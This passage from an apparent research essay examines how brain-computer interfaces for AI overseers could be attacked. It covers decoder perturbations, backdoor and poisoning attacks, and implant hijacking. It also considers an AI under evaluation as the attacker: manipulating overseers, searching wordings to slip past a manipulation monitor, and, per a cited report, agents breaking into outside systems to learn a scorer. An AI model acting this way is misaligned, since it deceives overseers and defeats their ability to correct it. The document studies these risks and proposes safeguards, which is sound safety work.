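which is a probability of 93%. The AI could then leave the deletion out of its report. If it would have confessed to an overseer who already knew, her verdict now depends on what the AI could get away with hiding.

Both experiments assumed an attacker who could read the EEG and control the screen, so neither attack required breaking into a device. An AI under evaluation could do both if it received its overseer's signals. Frank and colleagues suggest that software could warn users about suspiciously brief flashes, but it would not catch a file name in an ordinary list. They also expect an attacker to learn more over long periods, though day-to-day changes in electrode position would make this harder.

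The review *Privacy-Preserving Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) reports that other researchers have used EEG to infer people's identity, personality traits and cognitive abilities. In the warden experiment, however, the personality questionnaire did not clearly help the chatbot.

### Decoders: changing the verdict without changing the person

Some paralysed people type with a P300 speller. It shows a grid of 36 characters and flashes the rows and columns in turn while the user stares at the character she wants. The decoder then looks for the row and column that evoked the strongest response.

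In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found small changes to the EEG that made a speller's decoder detect a P300 where there was none. In recordings from two people, the speller then produced the attacker's character more than 90% of the time on average, and hardly ever the one the person wanted. The attack also worked on recordings from eight people with ALS.

The researchers attacked a second kind of speller, in which each character flickers at its own frequency and that frequency shows up in the EEG of anyone who stares at it. They tested the attack on the eight people, out of 35, for whom this speller normally worked best. It succeeded 70% to 100% of the time for six of them and less often for the other two.

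The changes to the P300 recordings had less than 1% of the power of the original signal, and people could barely see them in a plot. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. A simplified decoder shows why. Suppose it adds up n measurements, each multiplied by a weight of either +w or −w. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every measurement by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the total:

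deliberate change = n × w × ε

typical random change = √n × w × ε

A deliberate change to a recording has a larger effect than a random change of the same size because its shifts all add up instead of mostly cancelling out. A 0.6-second recording from 64 electrodes at 240 samples a second contains 9,216 measurements, so the deliberate change would have √9,216, or 96, times the effect of the random one.

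These tests used stored recordings, not live users. The attacker needed some earlier recordings to prepare the changes and, for the P300 speller, had to know exactly when the rows and columns flashed. Zhang and colleagues expect a user who kept seeing the wrong letters would stop using the speller. But they point out that an attacker could wait for a critical moment, and that a patient with no other way to communicate could not tell anyone the words were wrong.

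An overseer's decoder would make some mistakes even without an attack, and these could hide one. Suppose she rejects 200 actions and the decoder normally misreads 5% of her rejections as approvals. It would make ten such mistakes on average, and often three more or fewer by chance. An attacker who turned three more rejections into approvals would therefore leave no clear statistical trace. Three such errors would be hard to explain by chance on a keyboard, which registers almost every press correctly.

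An overseer who sends her verdict through a neural interface could catch a falsified verdict by reading it back on a display that the attacker does not control. This check does not work for a neural feedback signal, because she never chose to send it and so has no intended message to compare it with.

An attacker can also tamper with a decoder before anyone uses it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a few recordings that contain a particular pattern to the decoder's training data and labels them with a chosen output. The decoder learns to give that output whenever the pattern appears but otherwise works normally, so an auditor could test it on thousands of clean recordings and find nothing wrong. The pattern in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020) was a pulse that resembled common electrical interference. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion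 and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) describes a version that passes the signal through a specially designed filter.

The attack is easiest for someone who collects the data, processes it or builds the decoder, but it may also be possible from a distance. *Active Poisoning* (2024) describes a scenario in which an attacker puts altered recordings into a public dataset and an unsuspecting developer trains a new decoder on them. Decoders need a lot of data, so developers have good reason to use public recordings.

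Many developers may also adapt the same public model to their own users. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) describes this model as a shared weak point, because an attacker can study it to design signals that may mislead private decoders he has never seen. If all the decoders used by a panel of linked overseers came from one public model, the same altered signal might turn several rejections into approvals.

*SAFE* (2026) summarises several defences available to developers, including training a decoder on altered signals as well as clean ones. In *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, Chowdhury and Hossain (2026) report that their small neural network classified altered signals more accurately than three established designs did on two EEG datasets. But Zhang and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may break a defence that has worked in tests.

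### Implants: what researchers have shown and what they have simulated

In *Brainjacking* (2016), Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues analysed what could happen if someone took control of a deep brain stimulator without permission. Security researchers had already done this to other medical devices. In 2011 Jay Radcliffe, who has diabetes, got past the security of an insulin pump. Barnaby Jack later controlled a pump from 90 metres away and showed that he could take potentially lethal control of an implanted defibrillator.

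Pycroft and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had tried to attack a brain stimulator. This finding offers limited reassurance, because it dates from 2016 and because, as they note, hardly anyone examines an implant after it fails, so an attack might go undetected.

The simplest attacks would switch off a stimulator or drain its battery. These could seriously harm a patient, but would not let an AI steer an overseer's verdict. To influence what someone did, an attacker would need to control the stimulation more precisely. Pycroft's team was most concerned about conditioning, in which the attacker uses an electrode in the nucleus accumbens, the reward-learning region described earlier, to reinforce chosen behaviour.

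Pycroft's team considered this attack very demanding, because the attacker would need lasting control of the implant and a way to watch the victim. An AI under evaluation would already have part of what it needed, since it usually learns the overseer's verdicts. It would still have to take control of a stimulator, and very few people have an electrode in that region. The attack is also conjecture, because the team inferred it from the medical effects of stimulation and did not test it.

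Some newer stimulators adjust themselves to the patient's brain activity. Such a device might be safer if fewer people needed access to its settings. But an attacker could also change the stimulation by altering the recording, without touching the settings. Pycroft and colleagues compare this to attacks on industrial control systems. If a device both recorded an overseer's verdicts and stimulated her brain, a false reading could affect her brain as well as the record of her verdicts.

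Research on attacks that target individual neurons has so far relied on simulation. In *Cyberattacks on Miniature Brain Implants to Disrupt Spontaneous Neural Signaling*, López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2020) modelled part of a mouse's visual cortex, using an artificial neural network for a task in which the mouse escapes a maze. One attack stimulated many neurons at once, and another stimulated them one at a time. Both made the neurons fire less often and disturbed the timing. In *Eight Reasons Why Cybersecurity on Novel Generations of Brain-Computer Interfaces Must Be Prioritized*, López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and Martínez Pérez (2021) extended the work to eight attacks. Some silence neurons, and one makes each neuron do the opposite of what it otherwise would.

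The simulations assume that the attacker can already stimulate or silence the chosen neurons, so they provide no evidence about how hard it is to gain that control. They also measure neural firing rather than decisions, so disrupted firing in a model of a mouse's visual cortex does not show that an attacker could push a person towards approval.

In their 2020 paper, López Bernal and colleagues identify possible weak points that an attacker might use in Neuralink's published design, such as the Bluetooth connection and the phone that controls the device, but they did not test an implant. Most of the weaknesses they cite from actual tests are in recording devices. A project called Emokit broke the encryption of Emotiv EPOC headsets from before 2016, the make that Martinovic's students wore. Another team jammed a BCI's wireless link.

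Schroder and colleagues at Yale (2025) developed a hypothetical threat model for newer implants in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*. They judged remote attacks through a network to be a greater risk than physical tampering. Remote attacks are also more relevant to oversight, since an AI cannot physically tamper with a device but may have a network connection.

### Could the AI be the attacker?

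Researchers have mostly studied these attacks with human attackers in mind, such as a dishonest app developer or a blackmailer. An AI under evaluation could also benefit from a false verdict. In a brief independent investigation published in August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents under test had broken into an outside company's systems, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked. If a linked overseer judged such a test, her device and its decoder would be part of the scorer.

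The attacks require very different kinds of access.

| Attack | Access the AI would need | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what the overseer recognises | Her recordings and control of her screen | Volunteers wearing headsets |
| Altering the signal before decoding | The live signal, some earlier recordings and sometimes exact timing | Stored recordings |
| Planting a backdoor in the decoder | Its training data, and later a way to add the pattern | Stored recordings |
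| Taking over a stimulator | The implant or the device that controls it | Simulated neurons, and real implants of other kinds |

An AI that received the overseer's signals as part of its normal work could learn what she recognises without breaking any access rules. The other attacks could endanger a linked overseer only if someone were judging a capable AI through a neural interface, which nobody is known to do with a frontier system. The AI would also need a route to the device, to the phone or computer that controls it, or to the data behind the decoder. It would have to find an exploitable weakness there and be inclined to use it. The false verdict would then have to go unnoticed until it took effect.

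Developers could themselves give an AI the kind of access that makes a backdoor easiest to plant. A company that uses its own AI to write software might ask it to clean EEG recordings or improve a decoder, and later have a linked overseer evaluate the same AI. Keeping the AI off the device's network during the evaluation would not remove a backdoor already in the decoder.

An AI that had broken into an organisation's computers might find it simpler to change an overseer's stored verdict than to alter her neural signal, and it could change the verdict even if she had no neural interface. Attacking the signal would make sense mainly if the organisation protected its records better than its decoder. It could also help the AI by making the evidence support the false verdict. Suppose the overseer insists that she meant to reject an action. If the system stored her neural signal only after the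 AI had altered it, an auditor who ran the recording through the decoder again would still get "approve".

An AI might also mislead a decoder without breaking into anything. *Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2020) covers attacks that present misleading stimuli to evoke a chosen brain response. An AI trained on decoded approval could learn to do something similar by trial and error. Blinking and other facial movements disturb the EEG, which is why Martinovic and colleagues asked their students to relax. If a certain page layout made overseers blink in a way that the decoder mistook for approval, training would favour that layout, even though the layout had not changed anyone's opinion of the work.

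This possibility is conjecture, but developers could test for it. They could ask overseers for deliberate ratings of a random sample of answers throughout training, and keep those ratings out of the reward. If decoded approval kept rising while the deliberate ratings stayed the same, the AI would probably have learned to raise the signal without improving its work. The developers could then show overseers the same answers in a plain, fixed layout. If decoded approval fell, the original layout had been misleading the decoder or influencing a reaction that the overseers did not act on.

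## Brain signals that held up when an AI deceived a team

A brain recording can also contain information that is missing from a person's answer because of an AI's bad advice. The best evidence comes from *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether EEG could protect a team from an AI that gave all its members the same false information. The researchers came from three British universities and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which funded the work.

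### The drone task

Seventeen people wore a virtual-reality headset and an EEG cap and watched the view from a simulated drone. As each object came into view, a coloured marker appeared over it, red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. Participants had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target" and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They knew that the AI made mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Each person did about 150 trials in simulated daylight and another 150 with the light halved, which made the objects harder to recognise. The main results come from the low-light trials in which the marker was the wrong colour.

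The researchers trained a separate decoder for each participant. They took one second of EEG, from 0.2 seconds before the marker appeared to 0.8 seconds after, and calculated six measures for each of 32 electrodes, such as the average voltage and the strength of certain rhythms. A program selected the most informative of these 192 measures and fitted a boundary between the trials the person got right and those they got wrong. The further a new trial lay from the boundary, the more confident the decoder was. If d is that distance, the confidence is

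c = (|d| − smallest |d|) / (largest |d| − smallest |d|)

The participants never worked together. The researchers combined their separate results afterwards to simulate every possible team of two, four, six or eight people. In the "neuro-decoupled" strategy, a team's decision depended on the sum

S = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

where v is +1 if the decoder's label for that member was "target" and −1 if it was "non-target". The team chose "target" if S was positive. Since the decoder predicted whether a person would be right, it presumably kept her answer when it expected her to be right and reversed it otherwise. If so, the strategy still used her answer but ignored how fast or how confidently she gave it.

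The other strategies counted people's own answers, weighted equally or by stated confidence or speed. Mixed strategies gave half the weight to the person's answer and half to the decoder's label.

| How eight-person teams decided | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.6% |
| Answers weighted by stated confidence | 54.4% |
| Mixed strategies | 59.7% to 63.2% |
| Neuro-decoupled | 68.3% |
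| Best individual in the team | 82.6% |

The neuro-decoupled teams beat the majority vote by 25.7 points. The researchers had predicted that the teams would also beat their own best member, but they did not. However, an organisation would have to know in advance who that member was to rely on them instead.

### Why votes, confidence and speed failed

A majority vote corrects mistakes only if most people are usually right. If a false marker left each person with a 45% chance of being right, and they erred independently, a team of eight would be right only 39% of the time, and a larger team would be right even less often.

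Weighting by confidence helps if people who are wrong feel less sure. But a red marker that persuades someone she is looking at a target also gives her a reason to feel sure of it. Similarly, when Fetsch's team stimulated monkeys' visual neurons, the monkeys' confidence followed the altered evidence.

Weighting by speed assumes that people who answer quickly have seen the object clearly, but people can also answer quickly by obeying the marker. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that coloured the marker at once with one that took about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds. When the instant AI was wrong, individuals were right 50.2% of the time. Eight-person teams weighted by speed reached 74.1%, and adding EEG raised this to 81.8%. Speed was still useful in that experiment, and the gain from adding EEG was much smaller than EEG's advantage over a majority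 vote in the first study.

A third experiment from the group, *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), had no misleading AI. It tested 23 people and examined cases in which a simulated team was almost evenly split. In these cases, correct answers took 1.55 seconds on average and wrong ones 1.47, so weighting votes by speed favoured the wrong side. Weighting by stated confidence worked best, and in poor light it led 16-person teams to the right answer in 99.4% of split votes, compared with 88.2% for EEG. In good light, EEG weighting reduced accuracy on split votes to about 10% in teams of eight, because people had made too few mistakes to train the decoder to recognise them.

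Together, these results suggest that people's stated confidence is hard to improve on when nobody is misleading them, and that brain signals become more useful when somebody is. An organisation would often not know whether someone was misleading its people.

### How far to trust the result

The 2025 paper contradicts itself on its main finding. In the abstract, the neuro-decoupled teams were 68.3% accurate and did not exceed the best individual, but in the discussion they were 98% accurate and did. The paper also describes two ways of training the decoder. In the first, the program chose its measures before the researchers split the data, which can let information from the test trials leak into the decoder. In the second, it chose them from the training trials alone. The 98% figure may be left over from the first method. The paper states its hypotheses but mentions no preregistration, and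 the two descriptions suggest that the researchers did not fix the analysis in advance.

The source of the signals the decoder used is also unclear. The abstract points to visual areas at the back of the head, but the discussion emphasises an electrode near the left temple, where eye and face movements also produce signals. In the timing study, Baker and colleagues left out the electrodes at the front of the head for this reason. Their decoder still identified the object correctly in 70.1% of trials with a false instant marker, so facial movements are less likely to explain the effect.

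The samples are smaller than they appear. The researchers simulated more than 11 million team decisions by reusing about 5,100 decisions from 17 people. The timing study also reports 17 participants, with the same average age and number of women, so it is probably not an independent replication. If the slow AI was wrong in 10% of 150 trials, as programmed, the results for its false markers depend on about 15 objects.

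Baker and colleagues report that in the third experiment, the decoder predicted whether a person was right with 61.4% accuracy in poor light, significantly better than 50%. But people were right 77.6% of the time, so always predicting "correct" would have been more accurate. The decoder flagged 46% of wrong answers and 35% of correct ones, so a warning raised the probability of a mistake only from about 22% to 28%.

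With the slow AI, the decoder used brain signals recorded before the AI had misled people. The EEG window ended 0.8 seconds after the marker appeared, and the marker took at least 0.9 seconds to change colour. This timing suggests a simpler explanation for the results than the researchers' view that the decoder detected a conflict between what people saw and what the AI told them. An overseer could get much the same protection without a headset by writing down her own opinion before she sees the AI's.

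The researchers also scripted the deception by programming how often the marker would be wrong. The AI had no goal, received no EEG data and could not change its behaviour. The researchers ran the decoder after the experiment, so its output could not affect anyone's decision.

The judgements were also simple: participants chose between two options with the object in front of them, so their brains could register the correct answer even when they pressed the wrong button. An overseer whose AI has hidden a flaw in 2,000 lines of code may never have looked at the faulty line. If she hasn't perceived the flaw, her brain may contain no signal of it for a decoder to detect.

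### A monitor that warns of manipulation

A more ambitious idea is to show the overseer her own reactions. It came up in an online discussion of a story in which an AI manipulates someone through text. One reader asked how giving such an AI direct access to the person's brain could help. Another replied that an interface might make the user far more aware of her own mind. It would track which of her impulses the conversation was activating and alert her in real time, so she could notice when the AI was pushing her towards something she would reject on reflection. People can train this awareness through meditation, but strong emotions tend to overwhelm it, and a device could keep working when they do.

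This answers the claim that a link could only make things worse. The warden in Wachowiak's experiment read people's conversations, so it had access to what the chatbot wrote but not to its effect on the person. A brain-signal monitor would detect that effect, and the two might work well together.

But an overseer's brain response does not show whether the message that caused it was honest. A truthful warning about a dangerous program may frighten her, and a lie may calm her. If 50 of 1,000 messages were manipulative, and the monitor flagged 70% of those and 30% of the honest ones, it would give 35 correct alerts and 285 false ones. Only 11% of its alerts would be correct, so she would soon learn to ignore them.

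The monitor must also keep its output from the AI. Another reader in the discussion objected that a richer signal from the person would help the AI to model her and tailor its messages to her. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of manipulative messages. An AI that writes one without knowing how the monitor will respond gets past it 5% of the time. If it can write 100 versions and see which ones trigger an alert, and each version has an independent 5% chance of escaping, the probability that at least one gets through is

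1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

The monitor is equally accurate in both cases. The AI's advantage comes entirely from being able to choose after seeing the results.

How much the search helps the AI depends on why the monitor misses a message. If the cause was random noise in the EEG, the same message would probably trigger an alert the next time, and the AI would have learned nothing useful. If the cause was the wording, the AI could use that wording again. Better hardware would reduce the noise but might not prevent misses caused by wording.

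Hiding the alerts from the AI is hard because an overseer who receives one may pause, ask a sharper question or reject the work, and the AI can observe all of these through a screen. If developers train the AI on the overseer's verdicts, the training will favour manipulation that the monitor misses, even if they discard every verdict that came with an alert. Training on error signals favours hidden flaws in much the same way.

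### Once a model trains against the signal

The same problem applies to the drone study's decoder. Suppose half the objects were clearly visible and half were poorly visible, and its 68.3% accuracy were an average of 90% for the first group and 46.6% for the second. An AI that learned to lie only about the poorly visible objects would reduce the team's accuracy to 46.6%, even though the people and the decoder hadn't changed. The researchers' script spread its errors without regard to the EEG, so the experiment measured protection only against errors that weren't chosen to defeat the decoder.

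Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calls a related failure "neuroadaptive overfitting". An AI that assists a BCI user adapts to convenient signs of success, such as reduced effort or quick acceptance, and drifts away from what the user wants in the long run. In symbols, as the assistance a adapts,

ΔP(a) > 0 while ΔG(a) < 0

where P is the short-term measure and G is the lasting goal. Nagarajan compares this to sycophancy, in which an AI trained on human feedback learns to please people at the expense of the truth. For a linked overseer, P could be the absence of alerts, and G the accuracy of her verdicts.

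By this definition, only a system that changes in response to the signals it receives can overfit. That rules out the scripted marker but not an AI trained on brain responses, as in the proposals described earlier. Nagarajan's paper is a conceptual argument with no experiment, so it doesn't establish how fast or how large the drift would be.

Nagarajan suggests isolating the effect of an AI's assistance by holding the decoded brain signals constant and varying how the AI uses them. Researchers could adapt this idea to test a manipulation monitor. They would train one copy of an AI on verdicts from overseers who wore the monitor and another on verdicts from overseers who did not. New overseers, all wearing the monitor, would then judge work from both copies that contained known flaws. If the copy trained with the monitor triggered fewer alerts but got just as many flaws approved, it would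 have learned to avoid triggering the monitor without becoming more honest.

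## Safeguards and legal rules for an overseer with a neural interface

Most of the ways an AI could influence a linked overseer depend on a particular connection, which a developer can often leave out or put under someone else's control. Each of these measures has a drawback, and some remove the benefit that made a link attractive.

### Leaving out the stimulator

If a device cannot deliver current, magnetic pulses or ultrasound, no AI can use it to stimulate the overseer's brain, even if the device's software security is weak. A headset that only records is enough for oversight, because deliberate verdicts and error signals need only a recording. But a strict rule against devices that can stimulate the brain would exclude anyone who already has a deep brain stimulator. A developer could instead lock the stimulator's settings during evaluations, though that would not fully protect an overseer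 whose stimulator adjusts itself to her brain activity.

A device can also influence the brain without a stimulator. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany, 2025) mentions two consumer headbands, FRENZ and Elemind, that monitor a sleeper's EEG and play sounds intended to change it. The headbands create a closed loop using sound, and decoded neurofeedback creates one using what a person sees. Removing the stimulator is therefore not enough to prevent an AI from influencing an overseer's brain if the AI receives the recordings and controls the screen.

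### Keeping neural data from the AI

The developer has to keep recordings of the overseer's brain activity, and anything calculated from them, away from the AI under evaluation. Otherwise the AI could use her brain responses to find out what she recognises, search for wording that reduces her doubt, or train her brain activity through feedback.

The rule must also cover rewards used in training. This is a serious drawback because it rules out the neural feedback signals that Long and Zander hoped would improve AI training. The overseer could then use the interface only to give deliberate verdicts, which could be very useful if she is paralysed but offers little if she can type. The AI can also still learn from her behaviour, including how long she hesitates. A developer could hide her hesitation by releasing verdicts at fixed intervals, but this would slow the work.

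Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sandboxing, which confines a model to a restricted environment so it cannot access or send data without permission. They would also sandbox the hardware, because manufacturers increasingly build processors from small components made by different suppliers, and a compromised component could copy a user's data or bias the output. Running the decoder on a separate computer with no connection to the AI would be simpler, but it would not help if the compromised component were in that computer.

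### A decoder from another party

A developer can have an unrelated organisation build and run the interface's decoder without the AI's help, to keep the AI from biasing the overseer's recorded verdicts towards approval. This would also avoid the conflict of interest of a company having a stake in both the AI and the device.

An independent decoder can still make mistakes, and a panel of overseers who all use it will share them. Using one also gives another organisation access to the overseers' recordings. The Open Knowledge Foundation, which campaigns for open technology, wants people to have the right to move their trained neural profiles to other hardware. This would make it easier to replace a decoder that an overseer no longer trusted.

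A separate program can check a decoder's output before anything acts on it. Kim's *Safe & Intelligent Brain-Robot Interfaces* describes one called GUARDIAN, for robots controlled by EEG. In less than a millisecond, it checks whether the signal is reliable and whether the intended action is physically possible. In tests with four decoders, 94.2% to 97.0% of trials ended in a correct action or a correct intervention.

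That result is less impressive than it looks. The decoders were right in only 27% to 46% of test trials, and GUARDIAN intervened in 65.5% of trials on average. The least accurate decoder had the highest safety score because stopping a wrong command counted as a success. At that intervention rate, an overseer giving 120 verdicts an hour would be interrupted about 79 times. The check for whether a command is physically possible would also let every false approval through, since approving an action is always physically possible.

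### Confirming each verdict

A developer can require the overseer to give each verdict deliberately, read it back and confirm it. This catches decoding errors and unwanted completions if the display is accurate and any copilot is off. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a related rule for a robot arm. The system could use early, unconscious brain activity to respond faster once the user consciously intends to move the arm, but it would not be allowed to start a movement on that early activity alone.

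In the example of the AI copilot, confirming every decision added about a third to the overseer's working time. Confirmation also doesn't correct a judgement the AI has already influenced, because she would sincerely confirm it.

*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) tested a way for users to control when an implant decodes their speech. Speech implants normally decode attempted speech, in which a paralysed person tries to say the words. This is tiring, and the users preferred to imagine speaking. But a device that decodes imagined speech might also reveal private thoughts.

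The researchers recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people. Imagined speech produced activity similar to that of attempted speech, but weaker, and decoders trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance. Using decoders also trained on imagined speech, three participants produced sentences in real time, with 14% to 33% of words wrong when the vocabulary was 50 words. Two of them also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, and 26% to 54% of words were wrong.

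Decoders picked up some thoughts even when participants had not been told to imagine speaking. While one participant memorised a sequence of three arrows, the decoders could partly recover it from her brain activity, probably because she was repeating the directions to herself. When two others counted coloured shapes, the decoded numbers tended to rise during the count. Decoding people's free thoughts produced mostly gibberish. So current implants could not transcribe an overseer's reasoning, but they might pick up something as simple as a silent count of failed tests.

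The team's solution is to keep the decoder locked until it detects an imagined keyword. In real-time tests with one participant, it correctly judged whether she had imagined the keyword 98.75% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 93.23% to 99.97%, so the true error rate could be as high as one in 15. For decoders of attempted speech, the team instead trained them with imagined sentences labelled as silence. This prevented leaks on stored recordings without making attempted speech harder to decode, but nobody had yet tested it live.

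The keyword shows that the user wants the device to decode her words, but not that it has decoded them correctly, so an overseer would still need to check the decoded verdict. An AI that writes what the overseer reads might also be able to unlock the device by including the keyword, because Kunz and colleagues found that hearing or silently reading a word produced similar neural activity to saying it. For one participant, a decoder was 92.1% accurate at identifying which of seven words she had heard, compared with 80.0% for words she tried to say aloud.

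If an AI knew the keyword, it could put the word in a report, and the overseer might unlock the decoder by reading it. The decoder might then record the word "approve" in the next sentence as the overseer's verdict. This is conjecture, but the precautions are simple. The overseer could keep the keyword secret and change it regularly, and the interface could hide the AI's text while the decoder was unlocked.

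### A tamper-proof record

A record can help an auditor find influence on the overseer, though it cannot prevent it. It should contain the raw signal from the sensor, the decoder's output, what the overseer saw, her final verdict and every pulse of stimulation. To make tampering evident, the system can give each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone changed an old entry, the codes would no longer match. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate the codes, so the system should regularly send the latest one to an outside organisation.

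Storing the raw signal is easy for EEG and harder for implants. Three of Kunz's participants had 256 electrodes each, which the equipment sampled 30,000 times a second. At two bytes per sample, that is about 55 gigabytes an hour per participant, compared with 0.1 gigabytes for a 64-electrode EEG at 240 samples a second. Keeping only the processed measurements from the implant would take less than 0.4 gigabytes an hour, but the record would not show any tampering that happened before or during the processing.

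Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect AI models to fill in missing signals as implanted sensors deteriorate, and warn that the models could end up fabricating data that no longer reflects the user's intent. The record should therefore mark which signals the device measured and which a model reconstructed.

Even a complete record of the stimulation an overseer received would not explain how it affected her judgement, and the effect might be delayed. Keeping such records also puts her privacy at risk. Scientific American reports that when the Neurorights Foundation examined the policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies in 2024, nearly all had complete control over their users' data. An overseer would be better protected if an outside custodian kept the recordings encrypted and auditors opened only the sessions under investigation.

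### A second verdict from unlinked overseers

A developer can test whether a link affects verdicts by randomly assigning overseers to linked and unlinked groups and giving both the same work. If unlinked overseers approve 50% of it, the number of verdicts each group needs to detect a rise to 55% is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At 120 verdicts an hour, each group would need only 13 hours of work in total.

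However, the formula assumes that the verdicts are independent, and some people are consistently stricter than others. If each overseer gives m verdicts, and differences between overseers account for a share ρ of the variation, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 156 verdicts each and a ρ of 2%, the factor is 4.1, so each group needs 41 overseers instead of ten. A developer could find that many people to wear headsets, but could hardly find that many suitable overseers with implants. Fewer would be needed if the same people worked both with and without the link. But influence from a linked session could carry over into an unlinked one, since most of the first week's change in confidence in Cortese's experiment remained a week later.

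A higher approval rate among overseers with a neural link does not prove manipulation, because the link might help them recognise good work. The developer should include cases with known answers and compare how often overseers with and without the link approve bad work.

Equal approval rates among linked and unlinked overseers do not prove that the link is safe. An AI could learn from linked overseers which wording persuades people in general, then use it on everyone, raising approvals equally in both groups. To detect this, the developer would need another group of unlinked overseers to judge a copy of the AI that had never learned from linked ones.

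The test would almost certainly miss influence confined to rare, important decisions. Suppose 1% of cases are dangerous, and the AI influences linked overseers only in those, raising their approval rate from 10% to 90%. The overall approval rate rises by 0.8 points, from 50% to 50.8%. With 1,560 verdicts in each group, the test has about a 7% chance of finding a significant difference, barely more than the 5% chance it would have with no influence. Detecting the rise with 80% power would take about 61,000 verdicts in each group.

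Testing dangerous cases separately would require far fewer cases. With the same rates and independent verdicts, eight dangerous cases in each group would give a better than 90% chance of detecting the influence. But the developer would have to guess which decisions the AI would target and invent cases that the AI would not recognise as tests. If the AI intended to influence only one decision, such as the one to release it, comparing earlier verdicts would not reveal this.

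It would be safer to require an unlinked overseer's approval for every dangerous action. She should decide before she sees the linked overseer's verdict. If the linked overseer approves 90% of dangerous actions, the unlinked overseer approves 10%, and their errors are independent, then 9% get through instead of 90%. If 200 of 10,000 decisions need a second verdict and each takes ten minutes, the extra work is about 33 hours.

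The AI must not choose which decisions go to the second overseer, who has no neural link. She should also review a random sample of routine decisions, in case the AI has disguised a dangerous one as routine. The AI can still manipulate her through text. Having a second overseer also weakens the case for using a link, because someone without one has to judge every important action anyway.

### A device with a duty of loyalty

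Brain foundation models learn general patterns from large collections of brain recordings and can then adapt to new people and tasks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose giving the developers of these models a fiduciary duty to act in their users' interests, like the duties of doctors and lawyers. They argue that users need this protection because users cannot check how such a model interprets their brain activity.

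The duties would be loyalty, care and confidentiality. The device would enforce them using two models. One would decode the user's signals and propose actions, and a separate "guardian" model would check each proposal and block any that violated these duties. Experts would train the guardian by rating its decisions in simulated situations, testers would try to defeat it, and independent reviewers would monitor it for gradual changes.

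Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on ratings may learn to look compliant during evaluation and pursue other aims afterwards. Someone would therefore have to oversee the guardian too. They offer a design and a legal argument but no experiment showing how well a guardian would work.

Parts of it would suit a linked overseer well. The duty of loyalty includes avoiding conflicts of interest, which could bar a company from running the decoder if it also profits when an AI is approved. The duty also requires candour, so the device would have to alert her to anything that might prevent it from serving her interests.

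An overseer's interests can differ from those of the people who depend on her judgement. A device that calmed her after an alarming report might satisfy a duty of loyalty to her, even though her alarm could have led her to reject a dangerous system. Good oversight would also require a duty not to interfere with her judgement, even for her own benefit.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also describe an Australian woman with epilepsy whose seizure-prediction implant was removed after its maker collapsed. She called this "taking away a part of me". An overseer who depended on her device in the same way might find it hard to give up the work, even if she suspected that someone was manipulating her.

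### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) restricts manipulation by AI. Its recitals explain the purpose of the rules but do not create duties. According to the European Commission's *Recital 29*, machine-brain interfaces could make manipulation easier because they give more control over "what stimuli are presented to persons". This reasoning applies better to brain stimulation than to the use of brain recordings to find out what influences someone.

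The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act and has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers subliminal techniques that operate beyond a person's consciousness and techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban binds both providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them.

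Suppose a company's AI agent has learned to ask for approval when an overseer's neural interface detects little doubt, and she approves a payment that ruins a customer. The ban could apply, because it covers harm to another person and Recital 29 does not require anyone to have intended the harm. But if the AI learned the technique by trial and error, lawyers could dispute whether it was "purposefully" manipulative. Lawyers seeking to apply the ban could also argue that the technique was subliminal, but they would have to show that it worked beyond the overseer's consciousness.

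A change in the overseer's confidence might not count as a distortion of her behaviour if her verdict stayed the same. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on the draft law, recommended protecting people's preferences as well as their behaviour, because each influences the other. The ban in the final law still refers only to behaviour.

A larger gap is that the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Most people who train an AI or decide whether it is safe to release work in that period. If an AI manipulated a linked evaluator in a laboratory, Article 5(1)(a) would probably not apply until after release, and then only if the AI continued to manipulate people. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it does not mention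 a model's influence on its evaluators.

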